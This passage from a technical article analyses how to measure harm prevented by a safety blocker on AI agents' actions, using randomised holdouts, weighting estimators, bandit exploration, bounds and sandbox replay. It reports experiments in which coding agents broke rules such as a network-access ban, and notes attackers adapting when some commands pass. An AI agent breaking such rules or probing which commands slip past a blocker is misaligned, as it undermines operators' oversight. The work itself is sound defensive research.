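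Converting near misses into severe harms requires the ratio between the two. If the operator estimates that ratio from nine severe incidents elsewhere, it has an error of about 33%, which rises to about 39% when combined with the error in the near-miss count. The bigger danger is that the ratio is wrong for flagged actions. If the operator assumes 10 near misses per severe harm and the true ratio is 30 to 1, the estimate will be three times too high, and collecting more near misses will not reveal the mistake.

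The same problem affects estimates of how much a safeguard helps. Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with any reported injury but only 3 with serious injury, so the comparison is much more precise for the more common outcome. But the reduction was 82% for all injuries and 95% for serious ones. Applying the 82% to serious injuries would have predicted about 10 crashes instead of 3. That would have understated the benefit, but for a blocker the error could go either way. Injury crashes also fell by 96% at intersections but by only 48% in front-to-rear collisions, so a measure based mainly on one type would poorly estimate the reduction in the other.

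Simulation can supply many more events without harming anyone. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model gives a harmful answer by sampling from a version altered to be less safe. The researchers weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This is like weighting a holdout, except that they can make the rare event more common. They can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated sampling.

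*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead predicts what will happen in a full deployment by extrapolating from test queries. It measures how likely each query is to produce a bad behavior, then extends the pattern among the riskiest queries to the scale of the deployment. The forecast depends on the test queries resembling real ones and on the pattern continuing beyond the range of the test.

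An operator could use either method to estimate how often agents will propose a certain kind of dangerous action, which would improve the guess in the first step of the plan. Neither method shows whether the action would have done severe harm on a live system.

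## Setting the probabilities by risk and adjusting them as a contextual bandit does

After deciding how much harm to accept for the sake of the measurement, an operator divides it among the flagged actions. The invented service lets each borderline action through with probability 5% and each clear one with probability 1%. This is a poor choice for estimating total ordinary harm, even though it looks cautious.

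### The best fixed probabilities

Each flagged action adds $v_i(1-e_i)/e_i$ to the variance of the estimate. Suppose harm is yes-or-no and the operator has a calibrated prediction $p_i$ of each action's chance of doing harm. As derived earlier, $v_i$ is $p_i$ for plain inverse propensity weighting (IPW) and $p_i(1-p_i)$ for the doubly robust estimator. Letting the action through also uses up $c_i$ of the operator's limit, where $c_i$ is 1 if the operator limits the number of passed actions and $p_i$ if the operator limits the expected number of harms.

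The task is to make $\sum v_i/e_i$ as small as possible while $\sum c_i e_i$ stays at the limit $C$. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) solves the case of equal costs with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the same proof works for unequal ones:

$$\Big(\sum_i \sqrt{v_i c_i}\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_i \frac{v_i}{e_i}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i e_i\Big).$$

The left side doesn't depend on the probabilities, and the last factor is fixed at $C$. The variance is therefore lowest when the two sides are equal, which happens when $e_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{v_i/c_i}$. If the formula gives a value above 1, the operator uses 1 and divides what remains of the limit among the other actions. The four combinations are:

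| What the operator limits | Best $e$ for plain weighting | Best $e$ for the doubly robust estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Number of passed actions | Proportional to $\sqrt{p}$ | Proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ |
| Expected harm | The same for every action | Proportional to $\sqrt{1-p}$ |

The entry in the second row is constant because two effects cancel. An action that is twice as likely to do harm adds twice as much to the variance, which is a reason to let it through more often, but it also uses up twice as much of the harm limit.

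The next table applies these rules to the service. The first three designs let through 34 ordinary harms a month, and the last two let through 270 actions. The doubly robust column uses the true group averages as the harm model.

| Design | $e$, borderline | $e$, clear | Passed actions | Harms let through | Standard error, plain | Standard error, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used so far | 5% | 1% | 270 | 34 | 314 | 240 |
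| Same for all | 2.43% | 2.43% | 170 | 34 | 237 | 195 |
| $\sqrt{1-p}$ | 2.82% | 2.21% | 185 | 34 | 239 | 193 |
| $\sqrt{p}$ | 2.92% | 6.20% | 270 | 70 | 174 | 150 |
| $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 3.25% | 5.38% | 270 | 65 | 175 | 149 |

With a single probability for all flagged actions, the service would let through the same 34 harms but reduce the standard error from 314 to 237. It would also let through 100 fewer actions, leaving fewer outcomes to investigate. The last two designs are more precise still, but only because they let through about twice as much harm. Limiting the number of passed actions makes sense when grading them is the main burden, but for a blocker the main concern is usually the harm they cause.

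### When clear actions should pass less often

A lower probability for clear actions can still be right if they do worse harm. Suppose the operator counts every ordinary harm equally in the estimate but cares more about some of them when setting the limit. Then the 5-to-1 ratio is best for plain weighting only if a harm from a clear action is 25 times as bad as one from a borderline action. Severe harm could account for part of that difference, but if all 7 severe actions are in the clear group and each is as bad as 200 ordinary harms, the best ratio is only about 1.6 to 1.

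The better argument for a falling curve like Stripe's is that the operator may want to know about the borderline group specifically. Letting borderline actions through with 5% probability gives a standard error of 97 for that group's 500 harms, compared with 142 if all actions have the same probability. An operator deciding whether to stop blocking borderline actions could reasonably accept a worse estimate of the total in exchange.

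Suppose we measure the total cost of harms instead of their number, and every harm of a certain kind costs $s$. Under a limit on expected cost, the best probability of letting that kind through is proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. Harms that cost 100 times as much should therefore pass ten times as often, because rare expensive harms dominate the variance. Few operators would accept this, which is another reason to estimate severe harm separately.

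The probabilities don't have to be exact. With two groups, getting the ratio between their probabilities wrong by a factor of two raises the standard error by at most about 6%, and getting it wrong by a factor of five raises it by up to 34%. A rough prediction of $p$ is therefore good enough. Under a limit on harm with plain weighting, the operator needs no predictions for individual actions.

### Borrowing from research on labeling and recommendations

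The doubly robust rules come from work on choosing which cases to label when labels are expensive. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), by Zrnic and Candès, samples labels more often where a model is unsure and corrects for this by weighting. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to grading AI systems, where a cheap automated rater grades every case and a better, more expensive one grades some of them. They prove that the best probability of using the expensive rater is proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error, up to a maximum of 1. For a calibrated probability $p$ of yes-or-no harm, that square root is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. They also find that varying the probability of using the expensive rater helps most when some cases are much harder to predict than others. The service's two groups differ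 too little for this to help much. Letting through 270 actions at a single rate would give a doubly robust standard error of 153, compared with 149 for the best design.

These rules depend on the model being less confident where it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a harm model gives each of 100 actions a 99.99% chance of harm. With the scale used in the table, the $\sqrt{1-p}$ rule would let each through with a probability of about 0.03%, so one would pass about once in three years. If the model were wrong about these actions, the operator would have almost no chance of finding out. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) deals with unreliable error predictions by adjusting the sampling rule so that its variance is never higher than that of either the original rule or uniform sampling. A simpler safeguard for a blocker is to set a minimum probability of letting each flagged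 action through.

Douglas and colleagues ask a closely related question about recommender systems. A company wants to estimate how well a new policy would do, and can choose the logging policy, which is the rule that decides what users see while the company collects data. If the company knows the new policy and each item's chance of success, the logging policy should show an item in proportion to

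$$\pi_t \sqrt{\mu},$$

where $\pi_t$ is how often the new policy would show the item and $\mu$ is its chance of success. This is a version of Neyman allocation, a 1934 rule for dividing a survey sample among groups. In their example, users like one item 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. To evaluate a policy that shows the popular item 90% of the time, the best logging policy shows it about 96% of the time. For a policy that shows it only 10% of the time, the best figure is 25%.

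The choice of logging policy can greatly affect how much data is needed. In one of their simulations, 1,000 observations from a policy that favored promising items gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 observations from a policy that chose uniformly among 10,000 items.

The $\sqrt{\mu}$ here is the same as the $\sqrt{p}$ in the first row of the table of rules. In a recommender system, the measured outcome is a success, so showing likely successes more often both improves the estimate and pleases users. Douglas and colleagues prove that their best logging policy earns at least as much reward as the policy it evaluates. For a blocker, however, the measured outcome is harm, so the same rule lets through 70 harms a month instead of 34.

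Their results don't include a limit on harm, so some of them are unusable here. They show that the most accurate way to evaluate a policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation is to run it. An operator who wanted to measure what would happen without a blocker would therefore have to switch the blocker off. When the company knows nothing about the policy or the outcomes, the safest choice is to pick uniformly among the options, which for a blocker would mean letting half of all flagged actions run. They also consider only plain weighting and leave the doubly robust estimator to future work.

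Their advice about noisy predictions is more useful. They recommend moving each prediction a share $w = \varepsilon^2/(\varepsilon^2+\sigma^2)$ of the way toward the average before using it to set probabilities, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the prediction errors and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true rates. If the two variances are equal, a predicted harm rate of 1% moves halfway toward the service's average of 20%, to 10.5%. Under the $\sqrt{p}$ rule, this makes the pass-through probability about 3.2 times as high and prevents a very large weight if the low prediction was a mistake.

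### The blocker as an apple taster

So far the probabilities have stayed fixed. A contextual bandit changes them as it learns from the results of its choices. A blocker that works this way can allow or block each action, and only allowing the action reveals whether it was harmful.

Researchers call this apple tasting, after a problem that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced in 1992. In the version in *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023), a learner looks at each apple and either tastes it or throws it away. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never discovers the second kind. A spam filter has the same problem, because users seldom check the messages it removes. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) gives the example of a card company that learns whether a payment is fraudulent only by investigating it. Investigating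 is the safe choice for the company, but a blocker learns by letting an action through, which is the dangerous choice.

A learner that never tries options it expects to be bad can keep repeating its mistakes. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) prove this for lenders and similar decision makers who train a new model on the people an earlier rule accepted. If the earlier rule wrongly rejected a whole group, the new fixed cutoff that looks best on the available data may keep rejecting that group. Similarly, a blocker retrained only on actions it allowed could keep refusing a harmless kind of command.

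The simplest remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the learner usually makes the choice that looks best but picks at random with a small probability ε. A holdout that lets through 5% of flagged actions works much like this. If ε never changes, the total loss from exploring grows in proportion to the number of actions, even after exploring stops yielding new information.

A bandit avoids this by exploring less when it expects to make more decisions. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) gives a simple explanation of how much less. A learner that is currently blocking starts a probe, meaning a short run of allowed actions, with probability $\kappa$. Over $T$ decisions, the probes cost about $\kappa T$. A learner that probes rarely is also slow to notice when allowing has become the better choice, and this costs about $1/\kappa$. The total,

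$$\kappa T + \frac{1}{\kappa},$$

is smallest when $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{T}$, and is then $2\sqrt{T}$. Leaving aside constant factors, that is a probability of 1.2% for one month's 7,000 flagged actions and 0.35% for a year's 84,000.

### A rule that depends on predicted loss

Zhang, Vrousgou and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Contextual Bandits with Feedback Graphs*, give a formula that also takes account of how bad each action looks. Let $d$ be the predicted loss from allowing an action minus the predicted loss from blocking it. If $d$ is zero or negative, the learner allows the action. Otherwise it allows it with probability

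$$e = \frac{2}{4+\gamma d}.$$

The parameter $\gamma$ controls how strongly the learner acts on its predictions. For an action with $d = 0.5$, the probability is 3.7% when $\gamma = 100$ and 0.04% when $\gamma = 10{,}000$. As $d$ approaches zero from above, the probability approaches 50%, because the learner predicts little loss from trying the action.

Their proof weighs the expected loss in each decision against what the learner finds out. If the predictions are accurate, the learner loses little by following them. If they are inaccurate, allowing an action will probably reveal a large error, which improves later predictions. Zhang and colleagues count this information as worth $\gamma/4$ times the squared error revealed. They show that the expected loss, compared with the best choice, exceeds the value of the information by at most $6/\gamma$ per decision. Over $T$ decisions, the total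 is at most about

$$\frac{6T}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{4}R,$$

where $R$ measures how much worse the learner's predictions are than those of the best model available to it. A larger $\gamma$ reduces the first term and increases the second. The best $\gamma$ grows like $\sqrt{T/R}$, and the total loss then grows like $\sqrt{TR}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to a constant times the square root of the number of decisions so far, and tried constants from 8 to 128. With 128, $\gamma$ would pass 10,000 within the service's first month of flagged actions, while with 8 it would take more than 18 years. The theory therefore allows a wide range of choices for how fast exploration should fall.

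### What the regret bounds guarantee

Regret is the learner's total loss beyond that of the best rule. Grant and Leslie place apple tasting in a classification of problems where the learner sees only part of the outcome. Over $T$ actions, the best learner's worst-case regret stays constant for trivial problems, grows like $\sqrt{T}$ for easy ones and like $T^{2/3}$ for hard ones, and grows in proportion to $T$ for hopeless ones. Apple tasting is in the easy class, so the average regret per action falls toward zero as $T$ grows.

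Raman and colleagues report the original guarantee, which applies when some rule available to the learner classifies every case correctly. Suppose a learner that saw every outcome would allow at most $M_+$ harmful actions and block at most $M_-$ harmless ones. Helmbold and colleagues' method turns it into an apple taster that makes at most

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

mistakes on average. With $M_+ = M_- = 10$ and 7,000 actions, the limit rises from 20 mistakes to about 539, which is the price of not seeing what blocked actions would have done.

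Raman and colleagues prove that when no available rule is perfect, the best achievable regret is between $\sqrt{LT/8}$ and $3\sqrt{LT\log T}$, where $L$ measures how complex the available rules are. With $L = 10$ and $T = 7{,}000$ actions, that is between about 94 and 2,400 mistakes. Bounds like these show how regret grows but are too wide for planning a month's holdout.

A learner can achieve low regret without choosing at random. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chase and Mehalel that, when a perfect rule exists, the gap between randomized and deterministic learners is only a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a deterministic learner to decide which facts an AI agent should remember about a user. The system finds out whether a fact was useful only if it stored the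 fact, and only after a delay. The method stores a fact if an optimistic estimate of its usefulness is high enough, and it did better than every other method tested in the paper. But given the data so far, each fact's chance of being stored is either 0 or 1, so the log could not be used to make a weighted estimate of how useful the discarded facts would have been.

### Why measurement needs a minimum probability

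A bandit explores to make better decisions, so it can stop exploring an action once there is strong evidence that blocking is right. Measurement has to continue, because the operator wants to know how much harm the blocker is preventing now, even if it should clearly stay on.

To apply Zhang and colleagues' rule to the service, suppose one ordinary harm counts as a loss of 1 and blocking a harmless action counts as a loss of 0.05. The predicted extra loss from allowing an action is then $0.1 - 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.055$ for the borderline group and about 0.42 for the clear group.

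| $\gamma$ | $e$, borderline | $e$, clear | Harms let through per month | Standard error of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 4.3% | 144 | 148 |
| 1,000 | 3.4% | 0.47% | 21 | 453 |
| 10,000 | 0.36% | 0.047% | 2.2 | 1,428 |

In the last row, the bandit correctly blocks nearly everything and lets through only about two harms a month, but the standard error is larger than the 1,400 harms the operator wants to measure. In the first row, the measurement is good, but the holdout lets through more than four times as much harm as before.

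Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable when outcomes change over time. They consider a learner that must keep reporting an interval no wider than $w$ for the current difference between each option and a reference option. If nothing changes, this requires extra regret of order $1/w^2$ for each option, so halving the width quadruples the extra regret. If outcomes drift, old data become outdated, and the learner needs a fresh sample each time the difference might have moved by about $w$. With steady drift, halving the width can multiply the extra regret by up to eight. The learner incurs this regret even if the same option is best throughout and exploring does not improve its decisions. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) proves a similar tradeoff for experiments in which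 one person's treatment can affect another's outcome.

For a blocker, the practical answer is to give every action the estimate should cover a minimum probability, and let the bandit raise $e$ above it where more exploration would help. The minimum follows from the precision the operator wants. If no action has a probability below $e_{\min}$, the standard error as a share of the $H$ harms is at most

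$$\sqrt{\frac{1-e_{\min}}{e_{\min}H}}.$$

To keep it below 20% when $H$ is 1,400, the minimum must be about 1.75%, which lets through about 25 harms a month.

The operator also needs a maximum probability, because the bandit may explore heavily at first. Zhang and colleagues note that it would be natural to limit how often an apple taster takes the informative action, but leave this for future work. In the table, a maximum of 5% would reduce the harms let through at $\gamma = 100$ from 144 to 64. With a minimum of 1.75% and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, both groups would be at the minimum, so the bandit would be a uniform holdout. The operator would then have little reason to run the more complicated system, unless they expected the harm rates to change.

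### Estimating when the probabilities depend on earlier results

Changing the probabilities in response to results can bias a simple average. Suppose half the actions of some kind are harmful, and the operator lets one through, then a second only if the first does no harm. The observed harm rate is 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and zero a quarter of the time. These average 62.5%, although the true rate is 50%, because the operator stops collecting data when the first action does harm, so a harmless second action can't bring the observed rate down.

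Weighting by the recorded probabilities avoids this bias. As before, $e_i$ may depend on anything known before the draw, but it must stay above zero. Given everything that has already happened, $D_i Y_i(1)/e_i$ still averages $Y_i(1)$, so the total is also right on average. The errors of different terms are uncorrelated, so the variance formula still holds on average. In the example, the operator violated the requirement that $e_i$ stay above zero by setting the second probability to zero after a harmful result.

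The doubly robust estimator also remains unbiased if the prediction for each action uses only earlier data. But the usual normal intervals become less reliable, because an unlucky early result can affect the probabilities, and therefore the precision, long afterward. The confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and colleagues remain valid, except with deterministic learners like the memory system. They can be used with Thompson sampling, which Grant and Leslie study. A Thompson sampler draws a model at random, with probability proportional to how well it fits the evidence so far, and makes the choice that would be best if that model were true. The operator would have to calculate and record the resulting probability of allowing each action, which isn't always easy.

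Waudby-Smith and colleagues also assume that the learner's earlier actions do not affect which situations arise later. This assumption could easily fail for a blocker. If an attacker notices that one kind of command sometimes gets through and sends more of them, the holdout has changed the actions it is measuring. The weighted estimate is still correct for the actions that agents proposed, but it no longer describes what would have happened under a different blocker, because the attacker would have behaved differently.

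For most services, updating the probabilities once a month is probably better than updating them after every result. The holdout's probabilities then stay fixed within each month, so the operator can use the intervals described earlier for small numbers of weighted harms. Each monthly total is unbiased, so the operator can add the totals together.

### Evaluating other blockers from the same log

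The passed actions can show more than what the current blocker prevents. Consider a looser blocker that would allow some of the actions that the current one refuses. Let $g_i$ be 1 if the new blocker would allow flagged action $i$ and 0 if it would refuse it. The harm added by switching is an estimated

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\left[\frac{D_i\,Y_i(1)}{e_i} - \frac{(1-D_i)\,Y_i(0)}{1-e_i}\right].$$

The second term subtracts the harm that currently follows refusals. The operator only has to run the new blocker on the saved contexts to find each $g_i$, and can test any number of candidates without letting anything else through. In an average month, the first term gives these results:

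| Actions the new blocker would stop refusing | Harms from those actions | Standard error | Harmless actions freed | Harmless actions freed per harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 500 | 97 | 4,500 | 9 |
| Clear | 900 | 298 | 1,100 | 1.2 |
| All flagged | 1,400 | 314 | 5,600 | 4 |

Unblocking the borderline group would add about 500 harms and free 4,500 harmless actions. At the harm rates after refusals used earlier, 95 harms already follow refusals in this group, so the net increase would be about 405. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the operator weighs lost work against harm. If preventing one harm is worth blocking 20 harmless actions, the operator should keep the current blocker. If it is worth blocking only five, the operator should unblock the group. The exact interval for the group runs from about 330 to 720 harms, so the true ratio could be from about 6 to 14 harmless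 actions per harm. Both five and 20 fall outside that range, so either decision would be fairly safe.

If the operator tests many candidates and picks the one with the lowest estimated harm, that estimate will tend to be too low. Suppose the operator tests 20 ways of unblocking half the borderline group, and each would actually allow 100 harms. If the errors in the estimates were independent, the lowest estimate would average fewer than 30 harms. Candidates tested on the same log usually overlap, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The operator can avoid it by picking a candidate using one month's data and estimating its harm from the next month's.

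An operator who knows in advance which blockers to compare can also choose the probabilities to suit that comparison. Douglas and colleagues show that to evaluate several policies from one log, the designer should replace $\pi_t$ in their formula with the square root of the average of its squares across those policies. Suppose the operator cares equally about removing the blocker and about unblocking only the borderline group. Both options allow borderline actions, so that group's figure is 1, but only one allows clear ones, so the clear group's figure is $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71. Under the limit of 34 harms, the best probabilities with plain weighting are then about 3.0% for borderline actions and 2.1% for clear ones. The standard error for the borderline group would be 127, which is between the results of the original and uniform designs. For the total it would be 241, nearly as good as under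 the uniform design.

### Where the log has no support

Weighting works only if the log contains cases in which the system did what the new blocker would do. It fails for actions that the current blocker never lets through. It also fails when the probability of letting an action through is above zero but no such action has passed yet. Suppose a new blocker would unblock 40 clear actions a month, and the current one lets each through with a probability of 1%. There is a 67% chance that none of them pass in a given month, in which case the estimate of added harm is zero.

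Evaluating a stricter blocker has the opposite problem. The actions it would newly refuse were allowed to run, so the log records their results but not what agents would have done after a refusal. An operator who needs to know this can refuse a small random share of these actions and record the probability of refusal. The main downside is lost work, so this experiment is much easier to justify than letting dangerous actions through.

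Drawing once per task determines which alternative blockers the log can be used to evaluate. Suppose a task contains both a borderline and a clear action, and the system compares one stored random number with both probabilities, 0.05 for the borderline action and 0.01 for the clear one. If the number is below 0.01, both actions run. If it is between 0.01 and 0.05, the borderline action runs and the clear one is refused, as would happen under a blocker that had stopped refusing borderline actions. This happens in 4% of such tasks, so each one has a weight of 25. The system never allows the clear action while refusing the borderline one, so the log cannot be used to evaluate a blocker that would.

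Finally, the log doesn't show how agents would respond if a new blocker also changed the wording of refusals, the retry limit or the handover to a person. It doesn't cover new kinds of action that a later agent might propose, either. The operator can still use the log to reject candidates that would clearly allow too much harm, but would need a live trial of the new blocker to measure what the log doesn't cover.

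## Estimating harm from actions that must never be let through

Some flagged actions are too dangerous to let through even once in 1,000, so the operator sets $e$ to zero. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) point out in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* that giving every option some chance of being tried can be ethically or financially prohibitive when stakes are high. A blocker built on fixed rules has $e = 0$ for everything it refuses. *LEANGUARD* includes a proof that no call its policy denies will run, and letting denied calls through at random would break that guarantee. It always refuses more than just the worst calls. In one set of attack tests, 13% of the calls it stopped used tools whose effects it couldn't model, such as general shell commands.

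Suppose the operator of the invented service never lets through 200 of the 2,000 clear actions, and these 200 would all send data outside the company. If they ran, 150 would do ordinary harm and 5 would do severe harm. These last two figures are also invented, and the operator doesn't know them.

### What the data allow

Since none of the 200 actions ever passes, weighting can't recover their harm. Khan and colleagues split the total into a part with support, which they estimate by weighting, and a part without it, which they can only bound. If $n_0$ actions never pass and the worst of them could do harm $u$, then apart from sampling error the total lies between

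$$\sum_{e_i>0}\frac{D_i\,Y_i(1)}{e_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{e_i>0}\frac{D_i\,Y_i(1)}{e_i} + n_0 u.$$

For a count of harms, $u$ is 1. A monthly report for the service could look like this, with average results:

| | Flagged actions | Ordinary harms if allowed | Severe harms if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some chance of passing | 6,800 | 1,250 (standard error 289) | 2 (standard error 14) |
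| Never let through | 200 | 0 to 200 | 0 to 200 |

More months of data would reduce the standard errors relative to the totals, but the second row would still be 0 to 200 for every month. If the operator measured cost instead, and a single action could cause at most \$10 million of harm, the 200 actions could account for anywhere from \$0 to \$2 billion.

The range for harm prevented can start below zero, because the operator sees the harm that follows refusals and subtracts it. At the rates used earlier for harm after refusals, about 15 ordinary harms would follow these 200 blocks. Letting the actions through could have caused anywhere from 0 to 200 harms, so blocking them prevented between about −15 and 185.

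For ordinary harm, the gap is tolerable because its range of 200 is smaller than the standard error of the estimate for the remaining actions. For severe harm, the gap is too wide to give a useful estimate, but the operator loses little by accepting it. A 1% holdout would have needed about 30 years to measure severe harm anyway, and always blocking these 200 actions reduces the severe harm let through from 0.07 to 0.02 a month.

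### Leaving the class out

Dropping the second row and publishing 1,250 as the month's total would make harm appear to fall even if neither the agents nor the blocker had changed. An operator who began doing this in June would report a fall from 1,400 to 1,250 ordinary harms and, on average, from 7 severe harms to 2.

*A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes random failures of support, where few or no cases happened to receive the treatment, from structural ones, where none could. Several methods for trimming or capping extreme weights have a bias that shrinks with more data, but only when the failure is random. When it is structural, analysts usually estimate the effect in a smaller population that does have support, which can be reasonable if they say so. However, *DOLCE* (2025) points out that the cases without support are sometimes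 the ones the analyst wants to know about. That is clearly true here, because the operator excluded these actions for being dangerous.

Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, follows a stricter rule when evaluating how agents choose tools. If a policy would use a tool that never appears in the log, the evaluator reports the policy's value as "not identified" rather than dropping those cases, rescaling the remaining weights or filling the gap with a model's prediction. A blocker's operator could do the same and also report the range the harm could fall in. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, argues that bounds are the correct answer when there is no support and shouldn't be read as a sign of a weak method.

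### Narrowing the range by assumption

Khan and colleagues narrow such bounds by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. Suppose the operator had instead excluded every action with a blocker score above 0.95, that 200 actions had scores spread evenly between 0.95 and 1, and that 70% of the actions just below the cutoff were harmful. If the harm rate can't change by more than 2 percentage points for each 0.01 of score, the 200 actions would cause between 130 and 150 harms. If it can change twice as fast, the range is 120 to 160. If we assume only that the rate never falls as the score rises, the range is 140 to 200.

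Reporting several of these ranges shows how much the answer depends on the assumption, but the data can't establish which assumption is right above the cutoff. The 70% is also uncertain, since only about 18 clear actions pass each month at any score. The assumption is weakest when a rule excludes a particular kind of action. The blocker may treat sending a file to a colleague and sending it to a stranger as almost identical, but the operator forbids the second because its consequences are so different. For severe harm, the holdout usually contains no cases near the cutoff to extrapolate from.

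Some decisions can be made without knowing how much harm the forbidden actions would cause. Li proves that when two policies treat an unsupported action the same way, its unknown value cancels out of the comparison. An operator deciding whether to stop blocking the borderline group can therefore ignore the 200 forbidden actions, because both blockers would refuse them, provided agents react to those refusals the same way under both. If the new blocker would allow 40 of the 200, the difference in harm between the blockers is uncertain by 40 harms rather than 200.

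Li tested this on public tool-calling tasks after removing a quarter of the tools from the log. Neither policy's value could be determined in any of the five runs. The difference between them could be determined in all five when the new policy used the old one's choice wherever the comparison lacked support, but sampling error was still too large to certify an improvement in any run.

### Running the action in a saved copy

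The other way to learn about forbidden actions is to run them where they can't hurt anyone. For each refusal, the operator would:

1. Save the files, databases, agent's context and remaining budgets as they stood just before the decision.
2. Restore them later in an isolated environment.
3. Run the refused action there and let the agent continue to the end of its task.
4. Grade the result in the same way as for live actions.

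This is called replay, and it estimates $Y(1)$ for an action whose $Y(0)$ the operator has already seen. Since the operator can replay every refusal, each one counts once and there are no large weights. If the copies were perfect, replaying all 7,000 flagged actions would find all 7 severe harms in the first month.

### How closely reruns matched live results

The best evidence that this can work comes from Zhao and colleagues, who studied the reverse question. They had logs of agents running without a blocker and wanted to know what would happen with one, so they needed to find out what agents do after a refusal, whereas an operator with a blocker needs to know what agents would do if allowed to proceed. Both involve restoring the state at the moment of decision and continuing with the other choice.

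Their largest test used an agent with 27 billion parameters working on coding tasks in a sandbox. A smaller model scored each proposed command for risk. Harm meant executing a command that broke any of four rules, such as a ban on network access, and a fixed program checked for violations. The researchers logged 7,200 episodes without a blocker and saved the sandbox before every step with a high risk score. They considered two "retry gates", blockers that refuse a command and let the agent try again up to twice. The lighter gate would have refused at least one command in 14% of the logged episodes, and the stricter one in 41%. The researchers reran only those episodes from the saved states and finalized their predictions before looking at 14,400 live episodes run with the two gates.

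| Share of episodes with harm | Lighter gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 0.288 | 0.165 |
| Reruns from saved states | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Counting a refusal as the end of the episode | 0.2445 | 0.1002 |
| Skipping refused commands and keeping the rest of the log | 0.3108 | 0.1904 |
| Log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |

The range in the last row is wide because the log contains no refusals. The lower end applies if agents give up after being refused, and the upper end applies if they break a rule whenever they have a step left.

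The estimates from the reruns were within the margin of 0.015 that the researchers had set in advance, but the errors are larger as a share of the harm prevented. Without a blocker, 0.3445 of episodes were harmful, and the lighter gate prevented harm in about 0.057 of episodes. The estimate from the reruns would be 0.065, which is 15% too high. For the stricter gate, it would be only 4% too high. Counting a refusal as the end of the episode, which amounts to assuming $Y(0) = 0$ from then on, would overstate the harm prevented by 76% for the lighter gate and 36% for the stricter one.

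Live harm was also slightly higher than rerun harm in the study's two other comparisons, one with a smaller coding agent (0.030 against 0.029) and one with an airline service agent (0.4983 against 0.4975). The differences are tiny, but the 90% intervals for the two large tests exclude zero, so those reruns probably had a small real bias.

The researchers had also set a rule that a gate would be approved only if harm was at most 0.25 and task success at least 0.37, with allowance for sampling error. The stricter gate passed and the lighter one failed in both the reruns and the live tests. The figures calculated by treating each refusal as the end of the run would have reversed both decisions if taken at face value.

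### What the reruns cost

The reruns used 31,706 agent calls, 15% of what the live tests of both gates used. The earlier comparison, in which a smaller live test would have needed twice as many calls as the reruns, leaves out the 102,779 calls that produced the log. With those included, the smaller live test would have used less than half as many calls as the log and reruns together. For a service that already has its logs, the reruns take fewer calls.

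Saving copies of the sandboxes took 441 gigabytes in total and about three seconds per copy. At the same average size, copies for the service's 200 forbidden actions would take about 5 gigabytes a month, and copies for all 7,000 flagged actions would take about 190 gigabytes. A company's real databases would be far larger than these sandboxes.

The log also has to record when each harm happened. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the harm came before the blocker would have acted. In a test of a blocker that ends the episode, the highest harm rate consistent with 300 logged episodes, at 95% confidence, was 0.064 with the timing information and 0.159 without it.

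### What has to stay the same

Zhao and colleagues assume that only the blocker's decision changes, and that a restored run behaves as the live one would have. If the chance of harm in restored runs is off by at most $\gamma$, the overall rate is off by at most $\gamma$ times the share of episodes rerun. An error of 5 percentage points would shift the stricter gate's result by at most about 2 points. They also prove that if this possible error is as large as the gap between the true harm rate and the operator's limit, no number of reruns can reliably show that a blocker is acceptable. The stricter gate's harm rate was far enough below the limit to allow for a $\gamma$ of more than 20 points.

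The margin for error is much smaller for severe harm. If the service replayed all 7,000 flagged actions with a $\gamma$ of one percentage point, the total could be off by 70. That error equals 5% of the ordinary harms but ten times the number of severe ones.

Restoring the wrong state can distort the estimate. In one experiment, an agent that took over a workspace from another agent broke the rules in 11.5% of runs. The rate was just under 12% when it started from a saved copy of such a workspace, but 17.8% when it started from a clean one. Restoring is also easy to get wrong. In an earlier version of the study, all ten trial restorations from later steps failed their checks. All 3,961 reruns in the main test passed, but the checks compared only files.

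The operator also needs to keep the original model available, because a replay with a newer model doesn't show what the original would have done. When the researchers gave both models the logged inputs of 99 episodes, the original reproduced all 99 and the newer model reproduced none.

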